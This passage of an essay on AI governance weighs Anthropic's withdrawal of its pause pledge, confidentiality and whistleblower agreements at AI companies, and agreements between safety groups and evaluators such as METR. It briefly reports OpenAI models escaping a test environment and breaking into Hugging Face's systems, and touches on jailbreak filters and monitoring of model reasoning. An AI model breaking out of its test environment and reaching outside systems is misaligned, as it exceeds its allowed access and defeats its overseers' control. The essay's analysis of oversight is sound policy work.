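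That calculation leaves out the chance that a lone pause would persuade others to slow down too. Suppose a general slowdown would raise the chance of a good outcome to 90%. Pausing alone would then be better if it had more than a two-thirds chance of causing that slowdown. Karnofsky thinks it would have much less effect than that. In the political climate of early 2026, he expected a pause to make Anthropic look alarmist and help its rivals raise money and recruit.

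The gap between 80% and 60% is also Anthropic's own estimate of how much safer the world is with Anthropic in front. Other developers may well believe the same about themselves, and they can't all be right.

A second argument is that Anthropic had set its thresholds before anyone knew how to test for them. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the thresholds had proved far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But the tests didn't show that the risk was high, and by the time longer studies finished, more powerful models were available. According to Karnofsky, Anthropic still had no compelling evidence of high risk nine months after it activated ASL-3, despite a well-funded randomized trial. A company in that position can't justify a pause to others by pointing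 to a clear moment of danger.

Karnofsky also thought the pledge distorted the company's judgment. If crossing a line meant stopping, staff would constantly have to argue that a model was below the line, or that its safeguards were good enough. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like.

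The requirements at the next thresholds would also have been very hard to meet. Karnofsky reported that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of crossing those thresholds within two years. People generally took the old policy to mean that Anthropic would then have to protect its models from state-backed hackers. He saw no plausible way to do so in that time without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same as a pause. Anthropic cited a RAND report that called the highest level of such security "currently not possible".

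### Whether it was a prisoner's dilemma

Karnofsky strongly denies that the companies were in a prisoner's dilemma. He says some firms not far behind the leaders would see any unilateral pause as an opportunity. But that is also true in a prisoner's dilemma. For the situation to be different, some rival would have to prefer a race to a pause that *everyone* joined (P greater than R). A firm that was behind, hoped to catch up and thought the dangers small might well have that preference. A promise to pause if that firm did would then be useless, because the firm wouldn't want the deal.

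If that was the position in February, it may have changed by summer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Altman was talking about having to pace AI development, and that OpenAI researchers had signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". A company that prefers a general slowdown to a race, but fears being the only one to slow down, is in a prisoner's dilemma. Karnofsky had allowed that things could change, but Anthropic had withdrawn its pledge in February and could no longer use it as an opening offer in July.

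### What the old policy achieved

Karnofsky's evidence that the pledge changed Anthropic's behaviour is some of the best for any AI pledge, because it describes what happened inside the company. His main example is jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its restrictions. He believes Anthropic's models are better at resisting jailbreaks that seek help with chemical and biological weapons than they would have been without something like the policy. Researchers prioritised filters that screen users' messages and the model's answers, largely because the policy created pressure to have them.

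Besides building the filters, Anthropic needed teams with other priorities to run them on every product, keep their running costs low, deal with customers whose harmless requests they blocked, and get partner companies to use them. The policy gave these teams one stated goal and made a senior officer responsible for it. Once Anthropic had published a report on its safeguards, it would have to explain any weakening of them in the next report.

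The policy led to more investment in security, but Karnofsky thinks people were confused about what ASL-3 security required, and he isn't sure that focusing on model weights was the best use of the effort. He concludes that a public goal works best when it is ambitious and achievable.

That is good advice for managing a company, but the purpose of a pledge to pause is to let outsiders know what the company will do if it *can't* achieve the goal. The roadmap gives them much less information about that. Its goals do seem to motivate people. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) describes an automated system meant to find jailbreaks at least as well as all the participants in Anthropic's bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding flaws. The company completed this goal in October 2026, ahead of its January 2027 target. But Anthropic chose the goal because it was achievable, so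 meeting it is little evidence of what the company would do if safety required giving up a large part of its business.

### People who relied on the pledge

Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum where much of this debate took place, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the scaling policy bound them to a mast. They were alluding to Ulysses, who had his sailors tie him up so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. Habryka had been pressing the employees about what he saw as an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities. He says they disputed that promise and told him to hold the company to the scaling policy instead.

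So the pledge benefited Anthropic by answering a critic. Habryka argues that if the pledge had always depended on what other companies did, the policy could have said so. The clause about rivals in version 2.0 weakens this point a little, but it still let Anthropic lower its safeguards only in a stated situation and with a public admission of the danger, and a company that rewrites its policy needs neither.

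Karnofsky replied that a voluntary pause was never a main goal of these policies. He wanted them to push companies to work on safety and to give legislators something to copy. Habryka accepted that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent about this in their conversations, but objected to what other employees had said. Another critic wrote that many people had relied on the pledge, some of them in choosing careers. Karnofsky thought there was probably some truth in that, but was surprised by how few specific cases he had seen.

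Anthropic's chief executive has since supplied some general evidence of reliance. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because the company was known for some responsible practice. He asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was, so that those companies will copy it. He doesn't say how many named the pause commitment. But his strategy works only if people act on what Anthropic is known for, so the company should expect that some of them relied on its best-known safety policy.

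People can agree with Karnofsky about the policy and still think Anthropic broke a promise. One reader who had come to see unilateral if-then commitments as a bad approach welcomed the new policy, while others who could see its merits regretted the change. Karnofsky himself wishes the original policy had not given such a strong impression of making unilateral commitments. On Scanlon's account of promising, that impression matters more than what the drafters intended, because Anthropic knowingly created an expectation and gained from it.

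### Whether the reasons were good enough

The strongest reason for revising the pledge was that its thresholds didn't work. That justified better tests, but Anthropic also removed the consequences for models that failed. The pressure on staff to judge models as safe didn't require removing those consequences either, since Anthropic could have let an outsider decide whether a model had crossed a threshold. Version 3.0 provides for outside reviewers in some cases, and they may publish their disagreements, but they can't stop a model.

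The argument about rivals is a weaker reason for leaving. Their behaviour had been foreseen, since METR discussed the problem in 2023 and Anthropic wrote a clause for it in 2024. Anthropic also wrote in version 3.0 that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen". Like Hungary on the Danube, it withdrew before the other side had given it grounds. Karnofsky said that keeping the old policy until Anthropic needed the clause would not obviously have been wrong, but he preferred to act early because staff had to know whether to work towards achievable goals or towards safeguards that would make the risk very low.

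One of the three reasons Anthropic gave for dropping the old pledge was the difficulty of meeting the higher safety levels on its own. This is the weakest of the three, since Anthropic itself misjudged the difficulty. The company seems to accept that difficulty is a poor reason to weaken its new goals, since it says in version 3.0 that it will try not to make roadmap goals less ambitious simply because it can't meet them.

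Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, and one critic complained that long replies to him ignored the money at stake. His financial interest doesn't make his arguments wrong. But the board that approved the change had a similar interest in it, so the change didn't require agreement from anyone who had nothing to gain.

Anthropic handled the revision more openly than it had to. It published its reasons and kept the old versions of the policy online. It also rejected the easier option of defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 so loosely that it could easily comply. But it gave the public no advance notice, announcing the new policy on the day it took effect. The announcement doesn't mention pausing, so readers had to open the policy itself to find a plain statement of what had changed and why.

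### Why reputation and transparency didn't hold the pledge in place

Anthropic withdrew the commitment publicly, so exposure was certain. This did not deter the company, because the people who objected could withhold little that it needed. Nine months later it sold shares to the public. According to *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), it raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such offering ever. Researchers can withhold their work, and some prominent ones have broken with the company, but their public complaints are mostly about its use of AI to build better AI rather than the withdrawal.

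A careful reader of the old policy could have predicted much of this. The policy was public, but it was a promise rather than a precommitment, because Anthropic could change it whenever its board and management agreed to. Ulysses' sailors, by contrast, refused to untie him when he asked. Habryka similarly objects that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time.

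Anthropic's past conduct did little to help outsiders judge whether it would keep its commitment to pause. It put ASL-3 safeguards in place, which took real work, but it says it did so "at reasonable costs". ASL-4 would have been a harder test, and Anthropic rewrote the policy before reaching that level.

Anthropic may have been sincere in 2023 and later changed its mind for the reasons it gives. But a policy of keeping a pledge until it becomes very hard to keep, and then reconsidering, earns trust only from people who don't expect the reconsideration. A pledge of restraint matters most when rivals are racing and governments are unhelpful, and Anthropic cited those conditions for withdrawing its pledge.

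### Commitments that depend on judging rivals

The appendix on competitors resembles Gauthier's constrained maximization, since Anthropic promises to hold back if its competitors do. Such a promise is easier to believe than an unconditional one because the company gives up less by keeping it when others defect.

The second commitment carries a heavy burden of proof, since it applies only if there is strong evidence about *every* competitor that has a highly capable model or soon will. Suppose there are four such competitors, all of them careful, and Anthropic has an independent 80% chance of being able to confirm this for each. It will be able to confirm all four only 41% of the time, so 59% of the time the commitment won't apply even though every rival is careful. If even one rival is careless, the commitment doesn't apply at all, however safe the rest are.

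Two companies with the same appendix could both race without breaking their word. If neither has a strong safety argument, each can correctly say that its rival lacks one, and each would match the other's restraint if the other went first. Programs that cooperate by proving things about each other avoid this problem because they can read each other's code, but companies can see little of each other's work. Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

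The first commitment doesn't depend on rivals' safety, but it may rarely apply. Amodei writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company that delayed would use up its lead, and the commitment ends when the company believes its lead is gone.

Anthropic could have reversed the burden of proof by promising to pause unless it had evidence that rivals were careless. Karnofsky rejects such a commitment because it could force the company into a very costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea. He describes the appendix as a signal of the company's intentions and expects it to have little effect, good or bad.

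In June 2026 Anthropic took a more promising approach. Quartz (2026) reported on a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Marina Favaro, who leads the company's research arm, which said that the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI development. In a passage quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, the company promised to help build systems for checking whether other developers had stopped. If such systems existed, it expected to slow down or pause when other leading developers verifiably did so. This is only an expectation, but the systems would give companies a way to know what their rivals are doing, which the appendix lacks.

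### The November statement and the six-week delay

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, and a coalition of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It accuses the company of racing to build self-improving AI while warning against it, and of using safety branding "even as it has quietly weakened its safety pledges". Constantin (2026) reports in *‘Not a safe AI company’: MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* that CAIS listed the February rewrite among its three main charges. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November.

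The word "quietly" is only partly fair. Anthropic published a long explanation with the new policy, but the announcement left out the word that mattered most to critics. The signatures are weak evidence about the pledge. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside researchers who want to slow it down, and he probably was not relying on a promise to pause.

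Anthropic doesn't seem to have answered the statement directly. Amodei had defended the rewrite in October, in a reply to the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin, who had listed it among his criticisms. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei said the company needed the flexibility and pointed to costly choices it had made for safety, including strong safeguards against biological misuse and delaying a model called Mythos. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes the company, accepts that these choices were very costly, but thinks other considerations left it little choice in several of them.

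On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had made another costly choice, delaying the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, and the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights harder to steal. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Amodei on a separate step, pausing the general release of new models until the company had better filters against misuse. Amodei said no incident had prompted the pretraining delay, and that it could last longer if the company wasn't satisfied by January.

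Nothing in the new policy appears to have required the delay. Anthropic paused alone in November after saying in February that it couldn't commit to doing so. The pause is consistent with that statement, since Karnofsky had said a unilateral pause might sometimes be a good idea, and six weeks is far shorter than the years he feared under the old policy. But the delay suggests that Anthropic could have kept a smaller unconditional promise, such as a fixed period of extra safety work before each new generation of models. Amodei has since proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day version itself, according to Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

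It is hard to infer Anthropic's character from the announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened, so investors don't seem to have expected the delay to hurt the company. A reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and moved its computers to the next stage of work, as it would have done anyway. Outsiders can't tell from the announcement, but Anthropic has given evaluators from METR and other organizations employee-like access to its models, and they may be able to find out.

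Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and that he hopes to formalize its recent voluntary steps. A formal version would be as easy to withdraw as the 2023 pledge unless someone outside the company had to approve changes. He has suggested that Congress could give a federal centre the power to decide when a pause is warranted, so that Anthropic would no longer make that decision.

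## Agreements between AI companies and their employees

Outsiders learned that OpenAI had broken a promise to its safety team when people close to the team told reporters it had received far less computing power than the company pledged. Employees often see a broken pledge before anyone else, but most have promised to keep their work confidential. Companies also make promises to employees about pay, the treatment of people who raise concerns, and sometimes safety. Some of Anthropic's recruits, for example, may have relied on its pause commitment.

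### What employees promise

A confidentiality agreement prohibits an employee from revealing certain information, such as how a model is built, while a non-disparagement agreement prohibits her from criticizing the company, even if the criticism is true and uses only published facts.

A confidentiality agreement is much like Clara's request to keep her resignation secret. The company shows a researcher more of its work because she has promised not to pass it on. A non-disparagement agreement mainly protects the company's reputation, which makes it less risky for the company to break its other promises. In the formula for reputation, it lowers m, the probability that a breach becomes public. With the tradesmen's payoffs and a discount factor of 0.9, the risk of exposure deters a breach only if m is at least 0.11. If m is 0.2 when former employees can speak freely, the company does better by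 keeping its word, but if their silence cuts m to 0.05, it does better by breaking it.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticize the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had written about commitment races before he joined OpenAI, refused. According to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), he put nearly $2 million at risk.

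OpenAI backed down within days of the press coverage. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents, and that he hadn't known about it. OpenAI then told former employees that it would not cancel their equity and released them from the non-disparagement terms unless the company had made the same promise in return.

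OpenAI never took anyone's equity, but that is weak evidence that the provision was harmless, because a threat that works doesn't have to be carried out. Like the carpenter in October, the departing employees had already done their work. They were owed the equity for it, and OpenAI was asking them for a new promise before it would keep its own.

### The right-to-warn letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to Sayidali and colleagues, the signers objected to confidentiality terms so broad that staff could not speak up about risks. The signers said ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because they protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signers weren't yet illegal.

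The signers asked companies to stop using non-disparagement terms to prevent criticism about risk, to support open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way for staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a qualified independent organization. They also asked companies not to retaliate against staff who go public after other routes have failed. They sought only a limited exception to confidentiality, accepting that employees should protect trade secrets and should use the anonymous route first once an adequate one exists.

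Kokotajlo described pressures on OpenAI staff beyond their contracts. He told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on those who tried to publish research on the risks of AGI, and that the communications and lobbying teams had growing influence over what they could publish.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 now protects some of these warnings. It covers employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, and lets them report to the state's attorney general, to federal authorities, or to someone in the company with the power to act. They can report violations of the law, including a large developer's failure to follow its own published framework. They can report other dangers only if the risk is catastrophic, which the law defines as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

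SB 53 sets a high bar for early warnings. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw that an OpenAI model might escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face's systems, and told a government body. They think it is unclear whether current law would protect that employee. The break-in killed nobody, so under SB 53 the employee would have had to show reasonable grounds for fearing something much worse.

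Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a federal bill introduced in May 2025, would set a lower threshold for protection. It covers anyone who reports a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, whether or not the company has broken a law. Federal employees have had protection under that standard for decades. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, and extended it to contractors.

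The defence bill usually passes, which made it the proposal's best chance. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212, but a 50–46 Senate vote failed to bring that chamber's version to the floor. The watchdog group POGO wrote in September that the Senate might negotiate with the House using only its committee's text. In that case, the amendment would probably be included only if the negotiators added it.

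Even a good law is hard to use when a company can give another reason for a dismissal. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male employee and that the dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She denies the accusation, and outsiders can't tell who is right.

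### Anthropic's written promise

Anthropic made a promise aimed at agreements like OpenAI's in Section 4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0. The company says it will not impose non-disparagement terms on employees, candidates or former employees in a way that could discourage them from publicly raising safety concerns. It also says that any non-disparagement clause it offers will not stop anyone from raising those concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

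Outsiders can check this promise more easily than they could check the commitment to pause. One former employee with an improper contract could expose the company, and the policy already permits former employees to do so. The promise is also easy to keep, so keeping it is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a promise that required giving up a year's lead.

The promise covers criticism, not confidential information. Staff whose concerns involve confidential information can use a separate channel to report, anonymously if they like, that the company isn't following the policy. They can choose between at least two recipients, including an executive who doesn't report to the officer in charge of the policy. Complaints about that officer go to a board member. Anthropic promises to protect people who report. Ordinary staff also see the risk reports without redactions, so they can tell whether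 the public version leaves out something important.

Everyone the policy names to receive reports works for Anthropic or sits on its board. The reporting channel is for breaches of the policy, and version 3.0 has fewer firm requirements to breach than earlier versions. An employee who thought Anthropic was following its policy but still endangering the public could criticize the company openly, but she might have no approved way to show her evidence to an outsider who could judge it.

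### The dismissals of October 2026

On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Chan (2026), in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, reports both sides' accounts. OpenAI cited a "breach of trust". It said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Balesni said he believed the company had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. Korbak said he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said talking to METR was his job.

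The three had set out their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that they didn't believe they had dealt with outsiders beyond what their jobs required:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR in an investigation without precedent, for which "internal policies were being developed in real time".
- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable to human monitors. He says he kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything.
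- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. She says she had asked for the access to end, opened a sensitive message by accident, and told the executive within minutes.

They also denied leaking to the press about new model designs, and said the resulting article had damaged their work. The letter asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organizations, and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators access.

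At the end of the month, twenty House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, took up the case. They asked Altman to promise not to fire people for sharing safety information and to answer 11 sets of questions by 13 November (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). OpenAI had reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found that their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, were set to delete messages automatically. The researchers say they never gave confidential information to anyone outside the company.

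The deleted messages are weak evidence either way, since both someone leaking secrets and a careful person worried about hackers would want them gone. The senders also can't use them to clear themselves, which is a good reason for anyone who has promised confidentiality to keep records of what they tell outsiders.

If the rules were clear when the three acted, OpenAI was enforcing a promise it had relied on when it gave them access, but if managers were still working the rules out, OpenAI punished the three under terms that nobody had agreed to. No public evidence shows which is true. In 2024 OpenAI fired two other researchers, one of them from a safety team, for alleged leaking, and Woo and Palazzolo, in *OpenAI Researchers, Including Ally of Sutskever, Fired for Alleged Leaking*, couldn't establish what they had leaked either. Colleagues who don't know why someone lost a job will avoid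 anything that resembles what that person did, so an unexplained dismissal can discourage warnings even if the company had a good reason for it.

According to Constantin, the lawmakers' letter says that two OpenAI employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

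### Promises with a weaker claim

Hobbes thought that a covenant made out of fear still binds. He argued that a man who promises a ransom to get free must pay it unless the law releases him. This has some force as an argument about policies, because kidnappers won't free a captive who is known not to pay. But unlike the driver in the desert, who found the traveller already in trouble, a kidnapper creates the trouble he offers to end, so a policy of always paying will lead to more kidnappings.

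Signing an exit agreement was more like making a promise to a kidnapper than promising to pay a driver for a lift, because an employee who signed kept only what she had already earned. Gauthier's 1994 test is whether keeping her word leaves her better off than if she had never given it. By that test she might still have reason to stay silent, since she may be better off silent with the equity than free to speak without it. His account of fair bargaining gives a better answer, because it starts from positions that nobody gained by making others worse off. If the company had simply paid what it owed, she would have had the equity without signing, so she gained nothing from the agreement.

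This doesn't apply to every non-disparagement clause. A company may offer money beyond what it owes in exchange for signing one, and a person who freely accepts has made an ordinary bargain.

Secrecy weakens the claim further because it misleads people outside the agreement. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that a company is hiding a serious problem, and five people leave without criticizing it. If they assume each of the five would have spoken up 60% of the time about a real problem, the silence lowers their estimate to about 1%. But if a secret agreement meant that each would have spoken up only 5% of the time, the estimate should be about 44%. If the agreement had been public, people would have known that the silence was weak evidence.

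A promise to hide a danger also affects people who never agreed to it, and a company can't consent to a risk on their behalf. Asking what the parties would have agreed to, as Shavell does, gives the wrong answer here if only the company and the employee count as parties, because the people in danger would have insisted on an exception.

A researcher who has a reason to reveal a danger is still bound by the rest of what she promised. If the danger is that nobody monitors a certain kind of training run, she has a reason to reveal that, but not how the model works.

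### The cost of leaking whenever it seems best

If safety researchers leak whenever that seems to do the most good, a company may deny access even to those who would never leak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that giving a safety researcher full access is worth 10 to a company and that a leak would do 100 in damage. The company will give her access only if it thinks the chance of a leak is below 10%. It can't reliably tell which applicants would leak, so it judges them by what it knows of similar people. If one in five safety-minded applicants would eventually find a reason to leak, the chance is 20%, and the company denies full access to all five.

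The four who would have kept their word then lose their access, which leaves everyone else without four people who might have noticed a problem. Christiano makes this point about the thousand people who resemble you. The leaker is also likely to be wrong about some of the cases she treats as exceptions, because she sees only one part of the company and may not know what other teams have already fixed.

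The argument is limited because some companies would prefer staff who never warn anyone, even when a warning is justified. Researchers who promised whatever it took to get hired there would be useless once inside. A legal exception helps because companies can't avoid it by choosing more obedient staff, but the law can't make them hire safety researchers or share information with them.

### Writing the exception in advance

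An exception to a confidentiality agreement works better if both sides agree to it before anyone needs it, and if it names who will receive a warning. Suppose a hundred researchers each find what looks like a hidden danger, and ten are real. A competent outside reviewer, who has also promised confidentiality, recognizes eight of the ten and mistakes five of the others for real dangers.

| What the researchers do | Real dangers that come to light | Most times that secrets become public |
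|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Publish whenever it seems best | 10 | 100 |
| Tell the reviewer, who publishes only if the company won't act | 8 | 13 |

Using the reviewer preserves 80% of the safety value and protects at least 87% of the secrets. The second row also assumes that companies keep hiring such researchers. If leaks led them to hire a fifth as many, only two of the ten dangers would come to light. Eight out of ten is an optimistic estimate if the company picks the reviewer or can dismiss one who finds too much.

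Suppose Lena tests models at an AI company. Her contract forbids her to reveal the company's work, with one exception. If she reasonably believes that the company is exposing outsiders to serious harm, and her managers haven't dealt with it within 14 days, she may tell a named reviewer. The reviewer has 30 days to settle the matter with the company. The reviewer may then go to the attorney general, and after that to the public, revealing no more than necessary.

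In March Lena finds that the company's monitoring system skips ten training runs in which models use software tools. Her manager says there is no time to change it before the launch. She waits two weeks, then tells the reviewer which runs the system skips, but not how the model was built. The company shows the reviewer that nine of the runs had no connection to the internet, which she didn't know. The tenth did, and the company starts monitoring it. Its rivals learn nothing, and the company has no reason to show the next tester less.

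If Lena had gone to a journalist in March, she would have been publicly wrong about nine runs, and the company could have used those mistakes to dismiss her warning about the tenth. If she had said nothing, the tenth would have continued unmonitored. If the company refuses to act, the reviewer can go to the attorney general without anyone breaking a promise, since the company accepted that term when it hired the reviewer.

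Without the exception in her contract, Lena has to judge alone whether the danger outweighs her promise. She should still go first to her managers and then to officials the law lets her tell, because a mistake does less harm there than in a newspaper. If nobody with the power to act will listen, and the harm would be grave and imminent, she can defend telling the public about the tenth run. She should expect people to ask whether she tried everything else first, and she will need records to show that she did.

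## Agreements among AI safety organizations

Lena's outside reviewer needs an agreement with the company, and may need others with fellow reviewers. Many people who do such work belong to nonprofits whose one aim is to prevent a disaster caused by AI, and the companies' own safety teams share that aim. Two charity directors who agree completely about what does the most good don't face a prisoner's dilemma, so these groups might seem to need no promises either.

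AI safety organizations may share an aim, but they disagree about when dangerous systems will arrive, whether publicity helps, and whether evaluators who work inside a company make it safer or only make it look safer. So each group will sometimes sincerely believe that breaking an agreement serves the aim. Suppose five groups know of a flaw that they should keep private until a company has fixed it, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly deciding to publish now. If each acts on its own judgment, there is a 41% chance that at least one publishes. If they have agreed that three of the five must consent, the chance falls below 1%. The agreement does harm when most of the groups miss the same danger, because a group that sees it then has to keep quiet.

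### The argument for being unusually considerate

*Considering Considerateness* (Schubert, Garfinkel and Cotton-Barratt, 2017) argues that communities of people trying to do good should put a surprisingly high priority on being considerate, which includes being reliable as well as friendly. The direct benefits are usually small, but being considerate has larger indirect benefits because it improves a person's reputation and makes a community more cooperative. In passages reproduced on the philanthropy site Giving Compass, the paper argues that these effects are stronger for members of such a community, because considerate behaviour builds trust among people who need to work together and because outsiders judge the whole community by what its members do.

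Christiano's point about the thousand people who resemble you also applies to groups. A company that catches one safety group leaking a draft may trust all of them a little less. Schubert and his colleagues conclude that these communities may need to be "considerably more considerate than common sense morality requires". They accept that this has costs and that people sometimes shouldn't be considerate.

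Commenters on the paper's summary raised two problems. The first is that considerate people might stop asking busy experts for help, so the experts would hear only from inconsiderate people. Another commenter replied that people often like having the chance to help, so not asking isn't really more considerate. The second, harder problem is that someone can use demands for niceness as a weapon, for example by attacking members over small mistakes or threatening to leave unless they get their way. The commenter who raised it suggested checking whether the person is willing to have a conversation.

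The commenters also disagreed about gossip. One thought that considerate people shouldn't talk about others behind their backs, and another replied that gossip might be useful. Gossip matters for agreements because people have more to gain from breaking them in a community that thinks it unkind to say who did.

### Publishing a joint finding early

Suppose, with invented numbers, that two safety groups, Alder and Birch, discover together that a widely used test misses a dangerous ability. They agree to publish on 1 June, once Birch has repeated the experiment. In April, Alder learns that a parliamentary committee will vote on testing rules in May. Alder rates the joint paper's value to their shared aim at 10 and that of publishing alone in April at 16. Birch rates publishing in April at 4, because an unchecked result might be wrong and discredit later warnings.

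The condition for repeated dealings compares Alder's gain of 6 with the value of the future projects it would lose. Birch is certain to notice the breach. The two groups do one joint project a year, each worth 2 more than working separately, and each year there is a 70% chance that they will do another. The expected number of later projects is therefore 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, so Alder would lose about 4.7. That is less than 6, so Alder should publish in April. But if another group that works with Alder on the same terms hears about the breach and also stops, the loss doubles to about 9.3 and Alder should wait.

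Christiano's rule favours waiting to publish even if no other group hears of a breach. Under the rule, Alder has to imagine that Birch knew from the start that Alder publishes early whenever it thinks this best. Birch would then have withheld its data, which Alder values at 8.

| | Wait until June | Publish in April |
|---|---|---|
| The finding, as Alder scores it | 10 | 16 |
| Later projects with Birch | 0 | −4.7 |
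| **Total without the added cost** | **10** | **11.3** |
| Birch would not have shared its data | 0 | −8 |
| **Total with the added cost** | **10** | **3.3** |

Birch's opinion is also evidence, since Birch knows as much as Alder does. If Alder gives their two scores equal weight, publishing in April is worth 10, the same as waiting, and the lost projects then make waiting better. Alder may also be claiming too much credit. In *Doing good together*, the career-advice organization 80,000 Hours recommends treating people whose choices are "coupled" as a single agent when assigning credit for what they achieve. Alder couldn't have written the April paper without Birch's data, so Alder shouldn't get all the credit for the 16.

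Before breaking the agreement, Alder should ask Birch to change it. Birch, unlike the public, can release Alder from its promise. Birch might hurry the second experiment, or let Alder tell the committee that a result is coming. Better still, they could have agreed at the start that either group may publish after three weeks' notice, with the other's objections printed alongside. Alder could then have given notice in early April, and the committee would have had both the finding and Birch's objections before the vote.

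### Epoch AI and FrontierMath

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, kept an agreement with OpenAI at the expense of people who weren't party to it. In 2024 it created FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, published in January 2025, explains that OpenAI had commissioned 300 of the problems. OpenAI owned them and had access to the solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch was still preparing, where OpenAI would see only the questions.

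Epoch could publish evaluations of any model, but it needed OpenAI's permission to tell the public that OpenAI was involved. It asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November 2024, but didn't get it until OpenAI was about to announce its o3 model. Even then, Epoch didn't explain who owned the problems or who could see the answers.

Many of the mathematicians who had written problems didn't know these details. OpenAI was only partly responsible for this, because the contract let Epoch tell them that an AI company was paying, and Epoch admits that it should have done so more systematically.

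Keeping the problems confidential made sense because a model that has trained on the answers can't be tested with them. Hiding the sponsor made the scores less informative, because readers couldn't allow for the sponsor's access. Epoch has promised to disclose funding and data access to future contributors before they take part, and to the public from the outset. An evaluator should insist on both disclosures before signing, because it can't make them a condition once the work has started.

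### Access for METR and other evaluators

Evaluators had obtained better terms by late 2026. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team access much like an employee's. It also said that evaluators shouldn't depend on a company they evaluate or hold equity in it. Six METR staff got company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

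A Ukrainian report by Syzov (2026) quotes the publication terms between Anthropic and METR. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what it removed.

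METR's right to comment on removals makes the rest of the agreement believable. Without it, a reader who saw no problems in a report couldn't tell whether METR had found none or Anthropic had removed them. Anthropic also encourages its staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. That is worth having in writing, given that OpenAI dismissed three researchers in October after one of them had dealt with METR.

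Altman had pledged on 12 September that OpenAI would give outside evaluators similar access. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published principles for assessors later that month, which included time to fix problems before publication. On 16 November, the company announced agreements with METR and three other organizations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, covering conflicts of interest, disputes, conversations with employees and publication.

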